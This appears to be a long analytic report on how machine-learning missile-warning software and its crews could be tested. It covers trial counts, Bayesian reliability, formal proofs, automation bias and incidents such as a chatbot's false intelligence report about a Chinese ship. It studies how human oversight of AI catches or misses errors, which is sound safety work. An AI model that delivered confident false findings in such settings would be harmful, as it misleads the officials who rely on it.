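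Engineers can keep simulated data from triggering a real warning by tagging every simulated reading, but they also have to hide the tag from the machine learning program. If all the mass attacks in the training data had an exercise tag that the program could read, it might learn to report a mass attack only when the tag was there. Separate, much simpler software should read the tags and block any outgoing warning based on simulated data. Engineers would need to test that software very carefully too, because an exercise tag left on by mistake could block the warning of a real attack.

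## How much evidence a test would need

Even a perfectly realistic test proves little if it has too few trials. A program that fails one time in 20 has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten trials without a mistake, so ten clean trials can't distinguish it from an excellent program. Lower error rates take more trials to measure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Evaluators usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

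(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. The rule also applies to errors that occur at random times: if *T* years pass without one, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ *T* errors a year.

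### False attack warnings

Suppose a government wants software that falsely reports an attack no more than once a century. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300 years of data with no false warnings. Any false warning during the test would increase the amount of data needed.

| False attack warnings during the test | Years of data needed to show no more than one a century |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
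| 1 | 474 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

Developers can replay old recordings much faster than real time, but the infrared archive covers 56 years at most, because the first DSP satellite went up in 1970, as Albon reports. If the software processed all 56 years without a false attack warning, the test would show only that it gives one no more than about once in 19 years. If the developers had used half of the archive for training, the same result on the other half would show only a limit of one in nine years.

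A replay is much better at exposing bad software. A program that reports a false attack once a decade on average has a 99.6 percent chance of doing so at least once in 56 years of recordings.

Running many copies of the warning software on the same recording doesn't add to its test record, because every copy makes the same decisions. A hundred copies could do a century of testing in a year if each faced different new situations, as a hundred aircraft flying different routes would.

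Counting tracks instead of years doesn't help either. At 6,500 potential events a month, 56 years would contain about 4.4 million tracks. A replay with no false attack warnings would limit the false-warning rate to about one in 1.5 million tracks. But 78,000 tracks would arrive every year, so the limit would still be about one false warning in 19 years.

The same arithmetic applies to people. In the 66 years since the moon set off the alarm at Thule, no false alarm has led any country to launch nuclear missiles. From that record alone, we can conclude only that such launches happen less often than about once every 22 years.

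### Missed missiles

The Space Force's track filter discarded no real events in the study that Sodders describes. But if only about 83 of the 100,000 tracks were real, as the published ratio implies, the filter could still miss up to 3.6 percent of real tracks. This limit depends heavily on how many of the tracks were real.

| Share of the 100,000 tracks that were real | Real tracks | Highest miss rate consistent with no misses |
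|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,201 (the published ratio) | 83 | 3.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 12% (800 launches among 6,500 monthly events) | 12,300 | 0.02% |
| 50% (a deliberately balanced set) | 50,000 | 0.006% |

These limits are valid only if each real track is an independent trial. If two satellites recorded every launch, 83 tracks would come from only about 42 launches, and the limit would roughly double to 7 percent. The limits also don't apply if the developers chose the filter's threshold after seeing the study's scores.

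The limit also applies only to launches like those in the study. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini explain that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. A thousand test shots and satellite launches can therefore put an upper limit on the miss rate for such launches, but not for a mass attack.

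Few whole attacks are available for testing. A program that correctly recognized both of Iran's 2024 attacks on Israel would have two trials without a miss. That is too few for the 3/*n* shortcut, so evaluators would have to solve the exact equation, which at 95 percent confidence allows a miss rate of up to 78 percent. There have been no strategic missile attacks to test on, so no miss rate can be ruled out for either software or crews.

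### Comparing a program with a crew

Showing that a program detects launches more reliably than a crew takes more data than showing that it detects them reliably. Suppose a crew misses 2 percent of real launches and a program misses 1 percent at the same false-alarm rate. In a test with 100 launches each, the crew would miss about two and the program about one, and chance could easily produce that difference.

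If the crew and the program judge separate sets of launches, the usual formula for the size of each set is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For miss rates of 1 and 2 percent, the test would need about 2,300 real launches for the crew and another 2,300 for the program. Distinguishing 5 percent from 10 percent would take only about 430 each, but 0.1 percent from 0.2 percent would take 23,500 each.

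The time needed to collect 2,300 launches depends on which published count is right. At five or six real events a month, it would take about 35 years, but at 800 a month it would take about three months, which would make the comparison practical.

Testers need far fewer launches if the crew and the program judge the same ones. Each launch then serves both, which halves the total, and neither side can do better just by getting easier launches. Only the launches on which they disagree affect the comparison, and there are fewer of those if both tend to miss the same faint rockets.

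| How the misses overlap | Real launches needed in total |
|---|---|
| Separate launches for crew and program | 4,600 |
| Same launches, overlap only by chance | 2,300 |
| Same launches, crew also misses half of the program's misses | 1,600 |
| Same launches, crew also misses all of the program's misses | 800 |

A test that gave the crew and the program the same 2,300 real launches would also need about 2.8 million false tracks, at 1,200 per launch, and no crew could review that many in a special session. Leaving most of them out would make missiles common. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment missed far fewer cancers when cancer was common, so the crew might likewise miss fewer missiles than it would on a normal shift. Testers would do better to use the crew's decisions from its normal shifts and run the program on the same data.

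Comparing rates of false attack warnings directly is impractical with this method, because distinguishing one per century from two would take about 2,400 years of data for each side of the comparison.

### Why testing runs out

Aviation engineers have faced the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten.

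One false attack warning a century is a much looser requirement, equal to about one per million hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. Testing still could not confirm that a missile warning system meets it, mainly because there is only one world to watch, whereas an airline can gather experience from hundreds of aircraft at once.

They also describe an exception that might seem to help: if a system rarely receives inputs, evaluators can run centuries' worth of them in a short time. If a program had one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, evaluators could check even the one-in-a-billion requirement in 16 days.

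Attack assessments are infrequent. In 1979 and 1980, crews evaluated a possible threat to North America about twice a week, which is a rate of 10,400 times a century. To show that it would give no more than one false attack warning a century, software would have to assess about 31,000 such cases without giving a false warning. At one second per case, the test would take less than nine hours.

Finding 31,000 realistic cases is much harder. At two cases a week, the years since 1970 would supply fewer than 6,000, so simulators would have to generate the rest. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that cheap computing had made long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers were correct could be trusted.

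Building a system from several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. If two actually fail together once in ten million hours, the risk is more than 300 times higher, yet a 100-year test would probably not include even one joint failure. In the best-known experiment on such failures, which Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and simultaneous failures were much more common than independence would predict. Evaluators would have the same difficulty showing that infrared and radar software fail independently.

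Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that in one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault.

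Safety engineers have not agreed on how to solve this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini argue that what a test can show depends on the system and on what other evidence exists about it, so no single limit applies to all software.

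### Starting from other evidence

The rule of three uses only the test results. Bayesian methods also let evaluators count what they knew beforehand, such as the simplicity of the design or the developer's good record, so the test has to supply less of the evidence.

Without useful prior evidence, a Bayesian analysis is about as discouraging as the classical one. Littlewood and Strigini show that a system that has run for any period without failure then has an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failure. A 56-year replay without failure would therefore give an even chance of 56 more failure-free years, and only a 36 percent chance of 100 more.

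When evaluators have prior evidence, the amount of testing they need depends on how strong that evidence is and how they express it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain a cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference. Evaluators state only the few probabilities they can justify, then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

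Suppose evaluators are 75 percent confident, before a replay, that a program gives a false attack warning no more than once in 1,000 years. They have no idea how bad it is otherwise. The most pessimistic assumption is a 75 percent chance of exactly one warning in 1,000 years and a 25 percent chance of just over one a century, because that second rate is the hardest unacceptable one to rule out. After *T* clean years, the odds that the program meets the once-a-century requirement are

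3 × e^(0.01*T* − 0.001*T*) = 3 × e^(0.009*T*)

After 56 years the odds are about 5 to 1, or 83 percent.

| Confidence before the replay | Confidence after 56 clean years | Clean years needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 327 |
| 75% | 83% | 205 |
| 90% | 94% | 83 |

In each row, the replay adds less confidence than the evaluators started with. Evaluators who start at 90 percent confidence nearly reach their goal, but most of their final confidence comes from whatever justified the 90 percent.

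A developer's record is unlikely to justify confidence in a new system. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that puts the chance of success in a method's next project at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) if all *n* of its past projects succeeded. Ten successes would give 92 percent, but one gives only 67 percent. No developer has delivered ten machine learning systems for strategic warning, and showing that even one had succeeded would take centuries of data.

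The choice of prior can also greatly change how many trials a test needs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many failure-free trials would justify 99 percent confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. A standard prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, requires about 4,600 trials, while one of their cautious versions of it requires about 47,000. They acknowledge that for extremely high reliability, the prior assumptions will strongly influence the result.

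Salako and Zhao show that a long run of successes can eventually lower confidence in a program if evaluators suspect that the trials are not independent. Early successes suggest that the program is reliable, but after a very long run it becomes more plausible that the tests were too easy or that the test equipment was failing to detect errors. A perfect score on decades of quiet recordings should raise that suspicion, especially if the developers had access to the recordings.

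Evaluators also need to know what kinds of errors a program has made. Four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four false alarms or four missed missiles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when evaluators try to use them cautiously.

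### Extrapolating from near-failures

Evaluators can also get more from a short record by counting near-failures. If a program reports an attack when its score passes a threshold, they can measure how often harmless events come close and how quickly their number falls as scores rise, then estimate how often a harmless event would cross the threshold. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that justifies such estimates. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes how the theory uses moderately large observations to draw conclusions about regions with few or no data. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) applies it to neural network errors and finds that a small test set is enough to estimate how often large errors occur.

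Over 18 months in 1979 and early 1980, officers called 3,703 routine conferences, 147 to evaluate a possible threat to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. The second kind was about 25 times rarer than the first, and the third about 37 times rarer than the second. Officers called no missile attack conference in that period, but these counts still allow an estimate of how often they would call one by mistake. If mistaken missile attack conferences were 37 times rarer than threat assessment conferences, one would occur about every 14 years.

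But the estimate assumes that serious alarms are extreme versions of minor ones, and two of the four threat assessment conferences were not. Exercise data caused one and a faulty chip caused the other. Neither cause was related to the odd readings behind most routine calls, so studying near-failures among satellite tracks would not have predicted either conference.

Littlewood and Strigini give the general reason. A bridge fails when the load gets too heavy, so engineers can learn from how it behaves under lighter loads. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, without getting gradually closer to failure. Extrapolation should therefore work much better for a track classifier, whose scores mostly change gradually as a glint gets brighter, than for the computers that pass messages between command posts.

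### Proving properties of the software

Testing checks a program on some inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that it behaves correctly on every input the proof covers, including ones nobody thought to test. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the program meets it. A separate program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

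Formal verification used to take years of expert work, which made it too expensive for most software, but AI made it much cheaper in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

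For missile warning, engineers might now be able to prove statements such as these:

- The software never crashes, however many tracks arrive at once.
- Readings tagged as an exercise never reach the live display.
- The number of missiles on each screen always matches the messages from the sensors.
- The software never reports a confirmed attack without both an infrared track and a radar track.

No amount of replay could establish any of these for every possible input. A proof of the first would be valuable in a mass attack, which no recording contains.

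But each proof depends on its assumptions. Anthropic's proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one kind of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A proof about NORAD's message software in 1980 would have assumed that the chips worked, so it would not have prevented the false alarms.

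A proof also can't show that the specification matches real conditions. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a more fundamental problem than mistakes in proofs, which they expected better techniques to reduce. The computer at Thule may have met its specification, but its designers had not considered the moon. Engineers could prove that software reports a confirmed attack only when infrared and radar agree, but they couldn't prove that such agreement means an attack, because both sensors would also detect a weather rocket.

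*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) shows how much work it takes to make sure a proof applies to a real system, even a well-understood one. AI agents copied functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into a language suited to proofs. Before proving anything about a copy, the agents compared it with the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, because a proof about an inaccurate copy would be worthless. Developers of warning software can't check their description of a nuclear attack against a real one.

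Engineers could prove some properties of the classifier itself, such as that small changes in brightness never change its answer on a given track, or that it never gives a score outside the permitted range. But they can't prove that it will detect every missile plume, because nobody can write an exact definition of what a plume looks like to a satellite. That is also the reason for using machine learning. Engineers therefore have to estimate the miss rate for plumes from tests on recorded launches, with the sample sizes that the rule of three requires.

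## How crews and software perform together

Nearly everyone who proposes machine learning for strategic warning wants it to advise a crew. The crew can ignore a correct output or accept a wrong one, so the warning system's miss rate can differ from the classifier's tested miss rate. Comparing software with humans is therefore the wrong test for most proposals. Evaluators need to test the crew alone, the software alone, and the two together on the same cases. The experiment with six Space Force satellite operators compared the software alone with operators using it, but didn't test the operators alone.

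### Pairs compared with people and software alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Few of them involved generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covered generative AI and used AI agents to find and read the papers. Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive *g* means that the pair did better.

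| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Measured effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effects) |

In both analyses, the average pair of person and software did better than people working alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the comparison with people alone is the useful one where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Nuclear warning is such a case, so these results don't justify keeping software out of warning centers.

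The 2024 analysis also found that the result depended on who was better to begin with. Pairs gained where people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46) and lost where the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows the contrast well, because the AI was 73 percent accurate in both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
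| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the software. If so, a crew that reviewed every output of a very good track classifier might make the final results slightly less accurate on average. But average accuracy weights all errors equally, and a crew would be well worth having if it introduced a hundred errors on harmless tracks but stopped one false attack warning.

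In its September 2026 request, the Pentagon asked for explanations and confidence scores, but neither made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways.

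### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a crew reports an attack because the program does, despite contrary evidence. In an error of omission, a crew overlooks a missile because the program did not flag it.

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. The researchers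 had made up the suggestions, however, and users would presumably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30 percent of the time.

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested people reading pathology images with help from an AI. It found automation bias in about 7 percent of cases, although the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but the researchers think it may have made the resulting errors more severe.

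*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the most relevant military experiment, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice that they believed came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

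The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of the easier trials, where people could check the advice against the picture, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. These percentages are apparently out of all the easier trials, including those with correct advice. If so, the rates when the advice was wrong were about twice as high.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They correctly identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft, against 52 percent for the public, so they may just have been surer of their answers. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch their answers when told that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing, although that advice was no more accurate. A good test record could make officers more willing to accept wrong advice.

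A warning crew has some protection against automation bias because its members are experts doing their own job. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and all four tested experts on tasks from their own field. The difficulty of checking the software's output is a bigger worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Checking a fused infrared and radar track by hand takes far more effort than looking again at a picture of a wing.

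People can also reject correct output, a mistake researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### After a long run of correct outputs

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. This is partly reasonable, since checking takes time and a good program seldom needs it. But it means that improving a program doesn't always improve the combined performance of the program and its user.

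If a program's output is wrong with probability *e*, and the crew catches a share *c* of the wrong outputs, the rate of errors that get through is

*e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a program is wrong once in 100 outputs and a wary crew catches 95 percent of its errors. Five errors in every 10,000 outputs get through. A new program is wrong only once in 1,000 outputs, but the crew has come to trust it and catches only half of its errors, so five in every 10,000 outputs still get through. If the crew catches only 20 percent, eight get through, and the crew and program together do worse than before, even though the new program makes a tenth as many errors. These numbers are invented, but evaluators could measure both the program's error rate and the share of errors the crew catches, for instance by planting wrong outputs.

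In strategic warning, this problem would lead mainly to missed attacks. A program that assessed attacks would correctly report "no attack" for years, and crews would get used to accepting that answer. They would never have seen it correctly report an attack. This record could lead a crew to trust a wrong "no attack" or reject a correct "attack." The problem would be smaller in launch detection, where crews often see correct alarms.

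Long-term reliance on software may also weaken the skill that the human check depends on. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" essential for finding rare exceptions. Petrov described his 1983 decision in almost the same words.

### When the crew sees only what the software shows

A human check adds the most when the person judges the data separately from the software. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a presentation on reviews of nuclear power plants, argues that the review changes when people routinely see AI output before forming their own view. They also start to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the software could not have detected the problem.

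The error rates of a crew and a program working together depend on how they divide the work. Suppose that a crew alone misses 5 percent of launches and reports 4 percent of false tracks as launches, that a program alone misses 1 percent and reports 2 percent, and that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Launches missed | False tracks reported |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 5% | 4% |
| Program alone | 1% | 2% |
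| Both judge every track, and either can report it | 0.05% | 5.92% |
| Both judge every track, and both must agree | 5.95% | 0.08% |
| Crew sees only tracks the program passes, and accepts 30% of those it would otherwise have rejected | 4.47% | 0.66% |

The last row combines filtering with automation bias. The pair reports eight times as many false tracks as it would if both judged separately and had to agree. It also misses far more launches than the program would alone, because the crew can reject a real missile but can't recover one the program has filtered out. Deference reduces misses slightly, since the crew accepts some real missiles it would otherwise have dismissed. In practice, a faint missile would probably be hard for both the crew and the program to detect, so the benefits of two separate judgments would be smaller than in the table.

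One remedy is for the crew to record its own rating before seeing the program's, but this takes time. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, since some of the cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, even though they had already given their own answers.

Summaries can also hide errors when several command posts receive the same one. In June 1980, officers at different posts noticed that their screens showed different numbers, which helped convince them that the data were false. If one AI model wrote the same confident summary for NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon, officers there would have no such discrepancy to notice. They would all agree, but their agreement would be little more reliable than one officer's opinion. An error in the summary would be a common-cause failure, because it would mislead every post at once.

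### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 22 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, FlightGlobal reported. Three aircrew died. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide whether it was a returning bomber or an incoming missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

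The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated and found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that "operators were trained to trust the system's software," as quoted in MIT Technology Review. The board noted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but Iraq never mounted one. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

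The operators also had very little to check the software against. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly," and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft. Afterward, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic firing modes, according to the newsletter Trench Art. That change left the decision to fire with the operators but gave them no new information to base it on.

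Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, told the Los Angeles Times that there was never a reason to fire at an airplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. A crew could have applied this base-rate argument without any sensor. But it would not have saved the Tornado if the operators believed they were looking at a missile, because knowing how rare enemy aircraft are helps only after somebody has correctly identified the target as an aircraft.

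The shootdowns are good evidence that an operator's power to object is a weak safeguard when the operator has a minute, no independent data and training that encourages trust in the software. They can't be used to estimate how often missile-warning crews would fail to correct software errors, because nobody has published how often Patriot operators correctly overruled the software. The shootdowns also resulted from false alarms, so they provide no evidence about missed attacks. A Patriot battery fires its own weapons, whereas a warning crew reports to other people who can question its assessment.

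Information from outside a crew can help even when the crew itself makes the first mistake. In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who saw friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile.

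### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

On September 18, 2026, CNN published the original account of a more recent near miss, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four anonymous sources. During the war with Iran, an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program.

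The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error. One source told Lillis and Cohen that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war." CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

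The analyst evidently did not compare the chatbot's answer carefully enough with the underlying intelligence. The report's familiar format then probably made a chatbot's guess look like the work of several trained people, until the officials who stopped the operation examined where the report had come from. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), Sam Biddle correctly stresses that all of this happened under direct human supervision, but humans also stopped the operation.

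This case resembles attack assessment more than launch detection, because the chatbot was inferring purpose from mixed and incomplete intelligence. The comparison is still loose, since officials had time to trace the report's origin before the boarding, while a warning crew must give its first rating about three minutes after detection. One error also can't establish an error rate, either for chatbots or for analysts working without them. And the mistake came to light because it was about to cause an operation. If a chatbot had wrongly cleared a ship carrying weapons parts, nobody would have been sent to board it, and the conclusion probably wouldn't have been checked again.

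### What software can do for a crew

The strongest evidence for pairing crews with software is that people working with software usually outperform people working alone. In a randomized trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found significant invented or false statements in 6.5 percent of an AI model's responses. They caught most of these errors, and they made fewer errors overall with the model's help. Unlike a missile warning crew, however, they presumably had much more than three minutes per case.

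Software can relieve overload, and evaluators can measure how much that helps. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes one method. Participants sorted cases using rules that, applied correctly, caught 87 percent of targets with 4.6 percent false alarms. Each case took 9 to 15 seconds, so a careful person could finish 8 to 13 in two minutes. The researchers measured people's errors with 6, 9, 12 and 15 cases, then used the results to decide how many cases software should refer to a person. The experiments were small, with 18 and 14 usable participants, but the method would suit a warning center. A crew that is accurate with six tracks may make more errors with sixty, and software could handle the easy ones to keep the crew's workload manageable.

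Software could also point out disagreement between sensors without giving a verdict. A message that a certain radar should have detected the missiles two minutes ago, but hasn't, gives the crew something specific to investigate. It probably carries less risk of automation bias than a score of 0.97 for "attack," because the crew still has to reach the conclusion. The program works out the geometry and the crew judges the explanation, which is the kind of division of work associated with better results in the 2026 analysis.

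### Accurate information in a crisis

Faster processing could give leaders more time to think, but Slovic and Lin doubt that this would be enough. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in October 2026, they argue that AI can make human judgment worse even when its information is correct. Warnings, images and interpretations may arrive faster than people can absorb them, and accurate facts can mislead without context. For example, software might correctly detect missile launchers on the move, and a worried official might interpret the movement as preparation for an attack.

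They also describe psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered a ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported it. In a separate group, 27.6 percent supported a strike that would kill 2 million. When researchers showed people both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent.

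The survey involved no AI, incoming missiles or deadline, and its participants were members of the public rather than presidents or their advisers. It supports Slovic and Lin's claims about people much better than their claims about software. Its most useful result for warning systems is that changing the set of options changed people's choices, even though every casualty figure stayed the same. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises a similar worry about commanders under pressure who receive menus of algorithm-generated responses. Software that only detected launches would avoid that danger.

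## A test program and what each stage would prove

No military seems to have published a plan for testing machine learning in strategic warning, so the program here is based on evidence about crews, software and simulators. It also borrows from current Pentagon test policy, mainly *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing military systems that contain AI. The manual covers classifiers but excludes generative AI until the procedures for testing it mature. Official procedures would therefore exist for testing a track filter, but not for testing a general-purpose model that assessed attacks.

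### Fixing the claim in advance

Evaluators should write down the exact claim they are testing before anyone sees a result. For launch detection, the claim might be that, when judging SBIRS satellite tracks two minutes after first detection, the program misses no more launches than today's crews and reports at most half as many false tracks.

The document should also fix the program's threshold and say what counts as an event, which the published counts of monthly launches leave unclear.

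STRATCOM's instruction already defines some of the errors to count besides false reports and missed missiles. Hayes quotes its definitions of a "double release," in which one missile is reported under two track numbers, and "event mistyping," such as putting a theater missile in the wrong warning category. In a large raid, double releases could cause 50 missiles to be reported as 100.

The failure conditions should be just as definite, and they should apply however well the software performs on average. A version might fail outright if it discards a missile heading for North America, reports an attack when there is none, or goes down for more than ten minutes in a month.

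No test can measure how often a program would recognize a real strategic attack, so the claim made for attack assessment needs to be more modest. For example, evaluators could test whether the program reports every disagreement between the screens and the sensors within five seconds and identifies the sensors involved.

### Simple rivals

Machine learning should have to outperform a simpler method. For attack warnings, the obvious comparison is a fixed rule that confirms an attack only when an infrared track and a radar track match. If the rule took its data straight from the sensors, it would have rejected the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so a learning program that rejects the same three has not yet shown any advantage over it.

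The rule's weakness is that it has to wait about ten minutes for radar data on an ICBM, and longer if a radar is damaged. A machine learning program could be worth using if it reached the same accuracy sooner, so evaluators should compare the accuracy of the two minute by minute.

The machine-learning track filter could be compared with a few hand-written cutoffs, such as discarding any hot spot that stays in one place. Suppose the cutoffs removed 70 percent of false tracks and the learning filter removed 80 percent. With 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the cutoffs would leave 360 and the learning filter 240. The learning filter would remove 960 false tracks in total, but only 120 more than the cutoffs, and that difference is the gain from machine learning.

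A third rival should always answer "no attack," to remind evaluators how little a perfect score on old recordings means.

### Replay of recorded data

In the first stage, evaluators run the program on recordings that its developers have never seen. The manual requires an independent test set that includes unfamiliar cases and shares no examples with the developers' data. The testers keep this set from the developers, and a "trusted agent" helps maintain the test data.

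For missile warning, the agent should hold back data from whole wars and whole months for testing, rather than random tracks. It should take the correct labels from the launching countries or later intelligence, not from crews. Most of the test data should be SBIRS recordings, because the program will never receive data from the retired DSP satellites.

False alarms are harder to hold back for testing, since every developer knows about Petrov and the faulty chip. Testers could reconstruct these incidents with different dates, places and numbers of missiles, but unpublished alarms from the military's logs would be better.

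Testers also have to limit the number of attempts. If developers submit 20 useless versions, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 percent. Testers should therefore try each new version on some recordings they have not used in earlier tests.

Testers would mainly measure misses and false reports at the fixed threshold, and calibration. A pass would justify connecting the program to live data, but not showing its output to a crew. Testers could then estimate the error rate for launches like the recorded ones, as precisely as the sample size allows. The program would still be untested on new missiles and mass raids.

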